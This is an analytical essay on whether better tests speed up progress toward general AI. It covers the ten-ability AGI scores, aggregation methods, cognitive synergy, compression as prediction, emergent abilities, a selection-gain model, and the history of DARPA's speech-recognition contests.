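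Mueller set the target at the level of a two-year-old child. In one task, an agent with a robotic or simulated body has to find a red light in a room full of obstacles, sometimes moving things out of the way. In another, it sees arrangements of objects and later has to say whether it saw a particular one in that room. It also learns nouns, then adjectives, words for spatial relations, and finally verbs such as "chased", where it matters who did what to whom. At first the agent would only have to do each task competently. Later it would also have to show some patterns found in human performance, such as remembering things better after studying them longer.

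Nobody used the decathlon to test an agent. Mueller reports that the programme's first phase was for design and that the later phases received no funding. This fits the performance view fairly well, because researchers designed the battery in the first phase but still had no agent to take it. Simpson and Twardy thought that understanding the instructions might be harder for an agent than doing the tasks. The battery might still have been useful, though. Mueller wanted tasks that systems could manage within five years, and researchers might have learned a good deal from partial scores if the funding had continued.

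Simpson and Twardy also found gaps in the decathlon when they compared its tasks with Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides human intelligence into about ten broad abilities. The tasks had little or nothing on reasoning about new problems, reading and writing, arithmetic or reaction time. They recommended at least two different tests for each ability, and imagined a website where researchers could have their agents tested.

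### Ten abilities and two models

In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors used the same theory for *A Definition of AGI*. They scored two of OpenAI's models on ten broad abilities, each worth up to 10 points.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
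| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Many of the tasks are easy for people. To get points for long-term memory storage, a system might have to recall the name of someone it met yesterday, or summarise the ending of a draft novel it read the day before. Neither model got any points for this, and Hendrycks and his co-authors call it "perhaps the most significant bottleneck". Developers work around it by giving a model a lot of text at once, such as all the code for a project. The co-authors think this is expensive and fails when a task depends on weeks of accumulated experience.

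The tasks come with descriptions and examples but no fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time. Two graders may therefore reach different totals, but developers can't raise a system's score just by training on published answers.

Adam Khoja, one of the co-authors, also co-wrote *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), which examines what it would take to fix each ability on which GPT-5 lost points. On a test of spatial reasoning, for example, OpenAI's models improved from 43.8% to 70.8% between May 2024 and August 2025, against a human average of 88.9%. Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary research and engineering to fix almost everything except long-term memory storage, which they think needs a breakthrough about as large as the one that produced the first reasoning models in 2024. Khoja gives a 50% chance that a company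 will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

Their article also shows how a test can point to the wrong problem. Models did worse than most people on Raven's matrices, visual puzzles in which the test-taker continues a pattern. When testers described the same puzzles in words, the best models scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people. A team that saw only the first result might have spent a year improving the models' reasoning when the problem was probably their vision.

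### How much does a zero count?

The total depends on how one combines the ten scores. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a simple average lets strength in mathematics make up for having no long-term memory. He uses a family of averages instead:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores, as fractions of the maximum, and p controls how far a strength can offset a weakness. When p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, the weakest abilities count for more. At p = 0, where the formula is undefined, Fourati uses the geometric mean of the ten scores, the tenth root of their product. He then averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-4 7% and GPT-5 24%.

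GPT-5 still scores higher than GPT-4, as it would with any sensible method, because it did at least as well on all ten abilities. The choice of method has more effect on which improvements look worthwhile. If GPT-5's score for long-term memory storage increased from 0 to 3 points out of 10, the simple average would rise from 57% to 60%, but the geometric mean would rise from about 15% to about 54%. A team using the simple average would see the same gain from 3 more points for vision.

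Fourati's figures also depend on an arbitrary choice. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so he replaces zeros with one millionth. Using one thousandth instead would have doubled GPT-5's geometric mean. He supports his measure by noting that its results are close to the models' scores on two hard reasoning benchmarks, but this is weak evidence, since 24% on one scale needn't mean the same as 18% on another. *A Definition of AGI* already warns that a system could score 90% overall and still be severely limited by having no long-term memory, and it recommends reporting all ten scores, which seems wiser than looking for the perfect average.

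A more basic criticism is that the zero results from the rules of the test. In *a bad definition of agi*, a critic on the forum LessWrong argues that GPT-5 was bound to fail the memory tasks because the graders switched off external tools. The critic asks why written step-by-step reasoning should be allowed when a searchable store of notes is not, since both use a strength to make up for a weakness. The same product might score quite well for memory under Burnell and colleagues' rules, which allow built-in tools. Hendrycks and his co-authors justify their rule by arguing that looking up stored facts is a poor substitute for learning from experience. But researchers could check this directly by giving a system with notes a job lasting several weeks and seeing whether it improves.

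Later models have probably improved on GPT-5's total, but in August 2026 the official website of *A Definition of AGI* still listed only the two original scores. Earlier that year, Benjamin Todd guessed that GPT-5.4, with software that let it work as an agent, would score higher, especially on memory, but would not reach 100% on every ability. In *Do we already have AGI?*, he also doubts that 100% would be enough, because some of the missing abilities may be hard to turn into a benchmark.

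In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither named a definition or a test. It also reports that Astra scored 62.7% on a set of unfamiliar interactive games with the organisers' standard software, and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. The change removed nearly all of its failures, but it gave Astra memory only within a single session. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* points out that Astra loses what it has learned when the run ends.

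The performance view is easiest to defend when the failures are obvious, and they have become less obvious. In November, Mollick (2026, *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*) called Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI by his own definition, which covers only intellectual work on a computer. He still found important areas where it fell well behind people, but said these gaps were harder to describe now that they were no longer simple errors.

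Learning from experience may be following the same pattern. Hendrycks and his co-authors name it as the worst failure of the models they scored, while Burnell and colleagues list it among the abilities that most lack good tests. Both claims can be true. Anyone can discover within a day that a system has forgotten their name, and in 2025 that was enough to show developers what to work on. Once systems remember some of what they learn, developers will need a much better test to compare one that keeps a third of it for a month with one that keeps half of it for a week.

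## The view that partial progress cannot be tested

Goertzel and Wigmore's 2011 post suggested that researchers had failed to find a good test of partial progress because there might not be one. AGI researchers disagreed about every proposed test. Some thought that making coffee in a stranger's house, or answering questions about a story, would require most of a general intelligence, while others thought a special-purpose program could probably do it. The only way to find out was for many people to spend years trying to write such a program.

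### Six components out of ten

Goertzel and Wigmore start from the idea that a general intelligence with limited computing power needs several components that work together, such as different kinds of memory, each with its own way of learning. They call this cognitive synergy. They imagine a system with ten critical components that is dramatically impaired with only eight and can hardly do anything with six or seven. They then suppose that for any single task, some program simpler than the six-component system does much better.

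They give a plausible reason for this. A component that has to work with nine others must be more flexible than one that works alone, so it takes more effort to build. They found this with OpenCog, their own AGI project.

Some invented scores show what would happen if they were right:

| System | New Rules | Story questions | Making coffee | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six components | 4 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
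| Eight components | 15 | 20 | 5 | 13 |
| All ten components | 85 | 90 | 80 | 85 |
| Three special-purpose programs, one per task | 35 | 40 | 25 | 33 |

An eight-component system loses to the special-purpose programs on every task, although it is much closer to general intelligence. Averaging scores across the tasks doesn't help, because somebody can bundle the three programs together. Goertzel made this point in the comments under the post, and thought testers might defeat such bundles by using very different tasks, not announcing them in advance, and watching the systems learn. But the six-component system would still score close to zero, too low for the test to measure its partial progress.

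On this view, good intermediate tests are impossible, not just missing, so funding more of them would be a waste. Poor scores also aren't evidence that a project is on the wrong path. Goertzel did accept that a team can measure its progress if it assumes its own design is right, for example by checking how many components work. He thought the hard part was finding a measure that would persuade someone who doubted the design.

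### You can't get there from here

Richard Loosemore, who had made similar arguments before, replied that the problem was more fundamental than missing components. Developers want a small improvement in behaviour to need only a small change in design, but he thought it would often need a huge change, perhaps one that nobody could find. A team would adjust its system for months without improving it, and nobody would know why.

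Loosemore's version leads to different advice. Goertzel and Wigmore think a system that performs badly may be unfinished, whereas Loosemore thought it might be a dead end. He believed evolution had found a region of designs around the human brain where small changes do bring small improvements, so he wanted to copy human psychology as closely as possible.

Both versions can shield a project from being judged a failure. If a good design is expected to score low at an early stage, no score can count against it until the team says it has finished. Goertzel and Wigmore wanted a way to test their progress, but that doesn't help a funder decide when to stop paying. A team could reduce the problem by listing the design's components in advance and naming a date by which they should all work together.

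The hypothesis is easier to check than any one project, because Goertzel made predictions. He expected most AGI programs to do very poorly on varied, unannounced tasks until they reached a critical level of completeness. He then expected a large jump, which he called the "AGI Sputnik Moment", followed by steady progress.

His other prediction was about compressing text. A commenter, Josh Jordan, had asked whether the Hutter Prize was a good measure of progress that nobody could game. The prize, named after the co-author of the universal intelligence measure, rewards programs that shrink a file of Wikipedia text without losing any data. Goertzel expected small gains from tweaking existing compressors. He thought dramatic progress would be really hard, and that there might be no feasible progress in between.

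### Compression as prediction

Compressing text and predicting it are the same problem. A language model reads some text and gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Arithmetic coding uses these probabilities to compress the text. It divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible tokens in proportion to their probabilities and keeps the slice for the token that actually comes next. It then divides that slice the same way for the following token, and so on.

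Suppose the model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The last slice is 1/64 wide, and it takes about six bits to specify a number inside it. Someone with the same model can repeat the divisions and recover the text from that number. In general, the compressed length is about

−Σ log₂ p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

where p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) is the probability the model gave to token xᵢ after reading the tokens before it. A model that predicts better therefore makes smaller files. Apart from a constant factor, the average of this quantity per token is the prediction error, or "loss", that developers minimise when they first train a language model.

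Goertzel was right about small gains within the contest. The October 2024 winner, *fx2-cmix*, is a modified version of the previous winner, made partly by changing the order of the Wikipedia articles. The record for compressing the one-gigabyte file is about 110 megabytes, or 11% of the original, according to the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*. The organisers have paid out €29,945 so far.

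Progress in between did turn out to be feasible, but it happened outside the contest. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, used Meta's language model Llama 2 to compress the same file to 8.9% of its size. This would not win the prize because the rules also count the size of the decompressor, and the 14-gigabyte model raises the total to 1,408.9%. The rules also limit memory and disk space and ban graphics processors, the chips that normally run large models (Fraser, 2026, *The Hutter Prize*).

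It makes sense to count the decompressor's size, since otherwise an entrant could store Wikipedia inside it. Llama 2 had probably read much of Wikipedia in training, so its 8.9% overstates how well it compresses new text. DeepMind's Chinchilla gives better evidence of generality. Although trained mainly on text, it compressed patches of images to 43.4% of their size and recorded speech to 16.4%, compared with 58.5% for PNG and 30.3% for FLAC, the standard image and audio formats. These figures also exclude the model's size.

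### Does better prediction bring broader ability?

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, tested whether models that compress well also do well on other tasks. They measured how many bits per character 31 models from various organisations needed to compress web text, computer code and mathematics papers, all recent enough that the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. They compared the results with scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics. In each area, the correlation between bits per character and average score was about −0.95, so the better compressors almost always scored higher.

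This is roughly what Jordan had hoped for, a hard-to-game measure that improves along with many abilities. But Huang and colleagues tested models only before fine-tuning, because a model that has learned to answer questions no longer predicts arbitrary text well. They also gave the models no more than 1,900 tokens of text at a time, so their measure could not detect the ability to learn from weeks of experience.

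They left out poorly trained models too, and those matter most for Goertzel's prediction of a jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) tested models of three sizes on 12 tasks throughout training. Models with the same loss did about equally well, whatever their size. The models improved steadily from the start on eight tasks, including reading comprehension and common sense. On the other four, which were school and professional exams and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, they did no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. That loss is equivalent to giving each correct token a probability of about 11%.

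A team that had only the exams would have seen no progress for a long time, as Goertzel and Wigmore expected. But it could have seen the models improving by tracking the loss or performance on the eight easier tasks.

### Jumps and mirages

Researchers had noticed such jumps earlier. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability "emergent" if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, and they listed dozens of such abilities. Most involved doing a task after seeing a few examples in the prompt, without training aimed at that task. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters, for example, could hardly add three-digit numbers.

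One of their cases supports the claim that poor scores don't show that an approach is wrong. The Word in Context benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be to blame. Google's PaLM, which had a similar design but used about eight times as much computation, later did clearly better than chance. A team that took the low score as evidence against the design might have abandoned it when the model only needed to be bigger.

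*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that most of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and the model gets each digit right with probability p. If it scores a point only when all five digits are right, its expected score is about p⁵. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score goes from 3% to 17% to 59%, so a steady improvement in the model can look like a sudden jump.

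"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" uses GPT-3's arithmetic to test whether apparent jumps in ability come from how answers are scored. When answers were scored by the number of wrong digits, rather than as simply right or wrong, performance improved smoothly and predictably with model size. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. The paper also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of benchmarks, appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

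The same arithmetic applies to the ten components. If a task needs all ten and each works 60% of the time, the system succeeds 0.6% of the time. Raising each component to 90% raises the system's success rate to 35%. Cognitive synergy may therefore produce a jump in the final score while the components improve steadily. A test that gave partial credit would show the improvement, as prediction loss does for language models by giving some credit for every token.

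Some jumps remain under gentler scoring, so Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, went too far when it headed its account of the result with the claim that AGI will be foreseeable. Du and colleagues still found thresholds when they measured the probability a model gave to the correct answer. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, lists other tasks where changing the metric does not remove the jump, including modular arithmetic and some kinds of translation.

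Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found a cause for some of these sudden jumps in ability. They studied small language models with ten random starting points for each size. One task was to continue a sequence that had appeared earlier in the text. Some of the smallest models never learned it, and the others learned it suddenly at unpredictable times. The task required at least two attention heads, which are parts that select which earlier tokens to use. One had to look at the previous token and another had to copy the token that came next in the earlier sequence, which is a small example of cognitive synergy. When the researchers put the later attention patterns into a version from just before the jump, it could do most of the task.

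Larger models learned the tasks earlier on average, so jumps at random times can still add up to a smooth trend. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) forecast several supposedly emergent abilities from weaker models' scores on ordinary benchmarks. But *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that predicting scores on particular tasks has been much less reliable than predicting loss.

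### One number for many benchmarks

If jumps on separate tasks average out, a broad collection of benchmarks should show steady progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, using a formula much like the one for exam questions. It gives each model a single capability score and each benchmark a difficulty score, so testers can compare models that never took the same benchmark. On this scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly in a straight line with no sign of a sudden jump, although the formula assumes nothing about how capability changes over time. The research group Epoch AI publishes an updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which now uses 41 benchmarks.

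A single number is useful only if scores on different benchmarks rise together, and they mostly do. Epoch AI compared pairs of benchmarks from a set of 17 and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. The leading systems are no longer open to Goertzel's complaint about programs that could solve verbal analogies and nothing else.

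However, these correlations partly reflect the mix of old and new models. A model from 2019 is worse than one from 2025 at almost everything, so scores on almost any two benchmarks will correlate if they cover both old and new models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) looked at shorter periods. Among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, one common factor explained 92% of the variation in scores on four benchmarks. Among four models released after September 2024, when models specialised in reasoning arrived, it explained only 64%. The common factor may be weakening, though four models are too few to show much.

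It is also unclear why scores rise together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* suggests that either one underlying ability helps with everything, or developers work on each skill separately because customers want them all. The article finds slight evidence for separate work, since Anthropic's Claude models do better than their overall level predicts at long tasks using software, but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. If separate work explains most of the common factor, a rising index may partly measure progress on something like Goertzel's bundle of special-purpose programs.

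Unannounced tasks would help settle this. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports that models have improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game, which developers probably didn't train them on. But when models play a long board game repeatedly, they show little or no improvement from one attempt to the next. Goertzel's proposed test involved watching systems learn, so a jump in their ability to learn could still come.

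### Systems built from parts

Language models are an awkward test of the hypothesis because developers train the whole network at once to predict text, rather than assembling it from ten components. A half-trained model is more like a system in which all ten components work badly than one in which six work well and four are missing. It can attempt almost anything, so testers can measure how well it does.

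Goertzel and Wigmore also said their idea might apply to systems without separate parts. That broader claim now looks wrong for language models, whose intermediate versions have been measurable and useful. The narrower claim, about designs like OpenCog, is still open, because success with one kind of system doesn't show that six-tenths of another kind of system would score above the floor.

The narrower claim could matter again if developers add long-term memory to language models as a separate component. The memory may be almost useless until the model also learns what to save, when to look it up and which old entries to distrust. Early versions might score no better than a model with a simple notes file, even if the design would eventually work much better.

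## What each view predicts

A team with ten ideas for giving a language model long-term memory may have the resources to try only one at full size. Its gain depends on how good the ideas are and how well its test picks out the best one. A simple model shows how these two factors combine and helps work out what each side of the dispute should expect to see.

### Picking the best of ten

Suppose researchers test n changes to a system and keep the one with the highest score. Each change has a true effect, which is how far it would move the system towards general intelligence. These effects have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of s. The correlation between scores and true effects is r, which is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for a test that is no better than choosing at random.

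If scores and effects follow a joint normal distribution, a change that scores z standard deviations above average has an expected true effect of r × s × z. The expected gain from keeping the top scorer is therefore

gain = r · s · e(n)

where e(n) is the expected value of the largest of n random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists these values. With s = 1, the formula gives:

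| Correlation r | Changes tried n | e(n) | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 1.54 | 0.92 |
| 0.3 | 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 2.51 | 1.50 |

Doubling r helps more here than trying ten times as many changes. With the weaker test, the researchers would have to try nearly 600 changes to reach a gain of 0.92. Extra changes also help less and less. Going from 10 to 20 changes raises the gain by 21%, but going from 100 to 200 raises it by only about 10%. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows r or s for AGI research.

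The formula comes from people who select plants and job applicants. *Enhancing the rate of genetic gain in public-sector plant breeding programs* (Cobb, Juma and colleagues, 2019) credits it to Lush and calls it the breeder's equation. In the paper's version, the yearly improvement in a crop equals the genetic spread times the intensity of selection times its accuracy, divided by the number of years each round of breeding takes.

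The personnel psychologist Hubert Brogden reached a similar result for hiring tests in 1946. He found that r is the fraction of a perfect test's benefit that a real test delivers (Zeidner and Johnson, 1989, *The Utility of Selection for Military and Civilian Jobs*). If hiring people by their actual job performance would save a firm $300,000 a year over hiring at random, a test with r = 0.5 would save $150,000. Psychologists had earlier used an index, 1 − √(1 − r²), which made the same test look only 13% better than chance. That index measures how precisely a test predicts each person's performance, but an employer can choose well without precise predictions.

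### When one factor is near zero

Because the factors multiply, a good test helps little if all the changes are about equally good. Having many varied ideas doesn't help much either if the test can't tell them apart. The value of r is near zero when scores are all close to the test's minimum or all close to its maximum.

Heineman and colleagues found a case like this when they ranked 25 training datasets by the scores of small models and checked whether larger models gave the same order. On Minerva MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the rankings from models with 150 million parameters and models with a billion parameters agreed on only 51% of pairs of datasets. When the researchers instead scored the same problems by the probability a model gave to the correct answer, agreement rose to 90%.

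Under the model's assumptions, 51% agreement corresponds to an r of about 0.03 and 90% to about 0.95. The expected gain from picking the best of 25 would therefore rise from 0.06 to 1.87 without any new problems or training methods. But the researchers compared small and large models using the same scoring rule for both. The 90% agreement therefore shows that small models predict which large models will give correct answers more probability, not necessarily which will solve more problems.

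Changing how a test is scored can't fix a test that measures the wrong ability. Suppose the true winning rates of different versions of a system on games like those in New Rules have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and each version plays a fresh set of 100 games. With a standard error of 4.7 points, the scores correlate only about 0.54 with the true winning rates. Using 400 games would raise that to 0.79. But if skill at board games correlates only 0.5 with the ability to learn new tasks in general, the scores correlate 0.27 with that general ability after 100 games and 0.39 after 400, and adding more games could never raise the correlation above 0.5.

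### Which factor is cheapest to raise?

The bottleneck is the factor that costs least to improve for the same gain. A team that starts with r = 0.3 and ten changes could improve its test until r = 0.4, for a gain of 0.62, or try thirty changes, for a gain of 0.61. If better test items cost less than twenty more training runs, tests are the bottleneck. Two teams in the same year could have different bottlenecks because one has cheap computing power and the other has volunteers who write good questions.

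Drug companies may have been wrong to focus on screening more candidates rather than improving their tests. In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) tried to explain why the cost of developing a new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, even though chemists became able to make and screen far more molecules. They calculated that raising a screening test's correlation with results in patients by 0.1 often helps more than screening ten times as many candidates, and that screening more candidates barely helps when the correlation is very low.

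Better tests help less in the simple model than in Scannell and Bosley's. Raising r from 0.3 to 0.4 increases the gain from 0.46 to 0.62, but trying ten times as many changes instead increases it to 0.75. The results differ because Scannell and Bosley calculate the share of chosen candidates that succeed when successes are rare, whereas the simple model measures average improvement. Their result may be the better guide for researchers looking for one rare breakthrough, and the simple model for a team that makes small improvements every week.

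They also suggest why good tests might become scarce. Once a test that predicts well has helped researchers cure a disease, nobody needs it any more, so the diseases that remain are those with poor tests. This is a hypothesis, but AI benchmarks could follow the same pattern. If researchers solve the problems they can measure well, they will be left with those they measure badly, and a shortage of good tests would partly result from earlier progress.

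The breeder's equation shows that a test's speed matters too. Suppose a month-long test of learning has r = 0.6, and a one-week test has r = 0.3. A team that picks the best of ten changes each round would gain about 11 units a year from 12 rounds of the long test, and about 24 from 52 rounds of the short one. This assumes that gains add up from round to round and that the team can think of ten new changes every week. If it runs out of ideas, the slower test may be the better choice.

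### Where the model breaks down

The average effect of real changes may not be zero. If new methods help on average, researchers gain that average even if they choose at random, which favours the performance view. But most changes to a well-tuned system may do harm. If the average effect is −0.5, picking the highest-scoring of ten changes gives an expected result of 0.42 with r = 0.6 but −0.04 with r = 0.3, so the team with the weaker test would do better to leave the system alone.

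The effects may not be normally distributed either. Suppose one change in a thousand is worth 100 units and the rest are worth nothing. Ten changes include a breakthrough about 1% of the time, so even a perfect test gains only about 1 unit on average. With a hundred changes, the average gain is nearly 10. Rare breakthroughs make it more valuable to try many ideas, provided that the test can recognise a breakthrough. Shieber's contest for human-powered flight would have missed one, because springs would have beaten an unfinished aerofoil. If Goertzel and Wigmore are right that some components work only together, a change may have no fixed effect for a test to measure.

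The formula also gives only an average, and a high correlation doesn't rule out a very bad choice. Viola's *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) considers someone who uses a simulator to pick the best of several robot-control programs for each of several tasks. Even if the simulator's scores correlate 0.9 with real results across all programs and tasks, the correlation guarantees nothing once there are fifteen or more programs. The correlation may be high mainly because the simulator shows which tasks are easy, which doesn't help with choosing a program. This is a worst case, and Viola shows that the expected loss is much smaller when the simulator's errors are small and random.

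Finally, r falls when developers optimise hard for a test. At first they might try changes they think will improve learning, but once they look for anything that raises the score, more of their changes will raise it without improving learning.

### Four questions for the record

In terms of the model, the test-shortage view is that r is low. The performance view is that r is high enough, but the changes people try are too weak or too few. Those who doubt that anyone can test partial progress think r stays near zero until a system is almost complete. The three views lead to different expectations:

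| Question | Test-shortage view | Performance view | Partial progress is untestable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does progress speed up after a better test appears, if methods stay the same? | Yes | Only slightly | No |
| Do gains from new methods or more computing power hold up on tests written later? | Often not, if people chose the methods with poor tests | Mostly | Only for a nearly complete system |
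| Did developers build the first systems to pass a test for that test? | Usually | Often not | Yes, until a nearly complete system passes many tests at once |
| Do scores predict performance outside the test? | Weakly | Well | Not for partial systems |

On the first question, the size of the change matters. Raising r from 0.3 to 0.6 would double the gain from the same ideas, but if r is already 0.8, even a perfect test would add only 25%. The effect of a new test is hard to isolate because the test often arrives with prize money, training data and publicity. Organisers who follow Cohen's advice also choose tasks "slightly out of reach", so they may launch a test when methods were about to improve anyway. The best evidence would come from a field that got a new test but no new money or methods, and researchers would need a measure of progress that also covers the years before the test.

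Answering the second question gives a rough estimate of r. If researchers test a hundred changes and keep the one that scores best, its score will be about 2.5 standard deviations above average. With r = 0.3, its expected true effect is only 0.75 standard deviations above average, so about 30% of the apparent gain should remain on a new and accurate test. With r = 0.8, about 80% should remain. However, the new test may share the old one's faults. A gain on New Rules could carry over to a second set of board games and still be useless for anything else.

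Computing power complicates this question because, as Brundage (2015) points out in *Modeling Progress in AI*, faster hardware improves AI systems directly and also lets researchers run more experiments. The direct improvement needs no test to select it, so it fits the performance view. The extra experiments raise n, and their value depends on r. Brundage cites a study of several fields in which better algorithms contributed 50% to 100% as much as better hardware. But researchers may have found some of those algorithms only because faster machines let them try more. Running an old algorithm on new hardware would isolate the direct effect.

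The third question is hard to answer because a system can be built for a test to a greater or lesser degree. If a chatbot passes a reading test that its developers never mention, they may still have trained it on similar questions, or the answers may have been in text they collected from the internet. If a special-purpose program passes first, the test may have guided useful research, or the program's makers may have found a trick. Telling these possibilities apart requires knowing what the chatbot was trained on and whether the special-purpose program's methods later proved useful elsewhere.

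The last question comes closest to measuring r directly, but the answer depends on which models are compared. Suppose a benchmark correlates 0.9 with useful work across models from the past several years. The models a team is choosing between this month are much more alike. If their true abilities are only 15% as spread out and the test is just as noisy, the correlation among them falls to about 0.3. A benchmark that tracks the field's progress well could therefore be a poor guide to what to do next.

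The measure of outside performance also can't be just another benchmark. Scannell and Bosley warn that drug researchers can't treat a screening test as valid just because it agrees with other screening tests. In their model, adding a second test that closely matches the first but correlates poorly with results in patients can make the final choices worse. Likewise, a benchmark for AI programmers could agree with five others and still poorly predict whether a company can use the code.

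## Whether shared tests sped up speech and image recognition

People who claim that a good test can help a field progress usually cite speech recognition. Researchers worked on it for decades before they got a shared test in 1987, and the method that did best on that test dated from the 1960s.

### From Pierce to Wayne

In 1966 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, oversaw a pessimistic report on machine translation for the US National Academy of Sciences. Three years later he attacked speech recognition in a much harsher letter to an acoustics journal. He said the field appealed to funders in the same way as schemes for turning water into petrol. He complained that the typical researcher built an elaborate system that did very little or failed in some obscure way. He called the work "an experience, not an experiment" and said nobody learned anything definite from it.

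Pierce also thought that to type whatever people said to it, a machine would need intelligence and a knowledge of English comparable to a native speaker's. If he was right, transcribing speech would have been a test of something close to general intelligence.

Koch and Peterson (2024) used interviews, archives and publication counts to write *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, a history of AI research. They report that Pierce's criticism largely ended funders' interest, apart from one last attempt with hand-written rules between 1972 and 1975. The linguist Mark Liberman, who once worked at Bell Labs, describes 1975 to 1986 as a gap in which US speech recognition and machine translation had no research funding.

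DARPA ended the gap. According to Koch and Peterson, the idea of shared tests came from Allen Sears, a programme manager who had a small budget in 1985 and wanted to see immediately what the agency was getting for its money. Charles Wayne, who had just arrived from the National Security Agency, organised the first contest in 1987. Liberman credits Wayne with the whole approach.

### How the common task method worked

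The approach became known as the common task method. The sponsor publishes a task and training data for every team to use. A neutral examiner withholds the test data until the contest, and everyone scores their results with the same public software. The examiner in this case was the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST. DARPA also required the teams to share their methods.

The score was the word error rate:

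WER = (S + D + I) / N

Here S is the number of words the system replaced with wrong ones, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of words the person said. Suppose someone says "show me the ships near San Diego" and the system prints "show me ships near sandy eggo". It left out one word and replaced two, so its error rate is 3/7, or 43%. The rate can exceed 100% because added words count as errors.

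Agreeing on the scoring software took some work. David Pallett, who documented the tests for the Bureau, records that one system could print "CITRUS-1" for a particular pronunciation of "citrus", while another printed "San" and "Diego" as two words where the official list had them as one (Pallett, in *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures*). A strict scoring program would have marked both as mistakes. At first three organisations each supplied their own program, and the Bureau then combined the best features into one.

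In Koch and Peterson's account, the 1987 contest was between a system of hand-written rules from Carnegie Mellon University and a hidden Markov model from the company BBN. A hidden Markov model treats speech as a sequence of unseen states, roughly the sounds a speaker intends. It learns from recordings how likely each state is to follow another and what each tends to sound like. The software then looks for the words most likely to have produced a new recording. Linguists had dismissed this approach as "dumb engineering", according to John Makhoul, who helped build BBN's system. BBN won narrowly in 1987 and decisively in 1988, when DARPA invited five more teams.

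The first contest was less fair than it sounds. According to Pallett, BBN tested its system in March 1987 on 100 sentences from four people. The system had to learn each speaker's voice beforehand. About a month later, Carnegie Mellon tested a system meant to work for any speaker, using 100 different sentences from ten people. BBN had also written the 2,800 sentences from which the recordings came. In June 1988 the Bureau chose a single set of 300 sentences for both kinds of system, so the second result deserves more weight. By then Carnegie Mellon had a new system, Sphinx, which also used hidden Markov models.

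Three hundred sentences of about eight words each contain some 2,400 words. If a system gets 10% of them wrong and the errors are independent, the standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 2400), or about 0.6 percentage points. The real figure would be larger, since errors cluster around difficult speakers. Even so, an hour's work on a speech test yields many more scored items than a hundred board games do in New Rules, and a system that gets most words wrong still earns some credit.

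The scoring software understated the error rates of bad systems, though the discrepancy was tiny for good ones. Pallett reports a simulation of a system that got only 19% of words right. Its true error rate works out at about 181%, but the software would have reported about 154%, because it matched words that agreed only by chance.

### Why did it work?

The first of Liberman's three reasons is that funding could resume, because funders no longer had to trust researchers' own accounts of their work. Koch and Peterson quote a history of DARPA's 1980s computing programme, according to which managers who couldn't assess the research judged it partly by the speakers' body language and perspiration, signs that were harder to interpret than a falling error rate.

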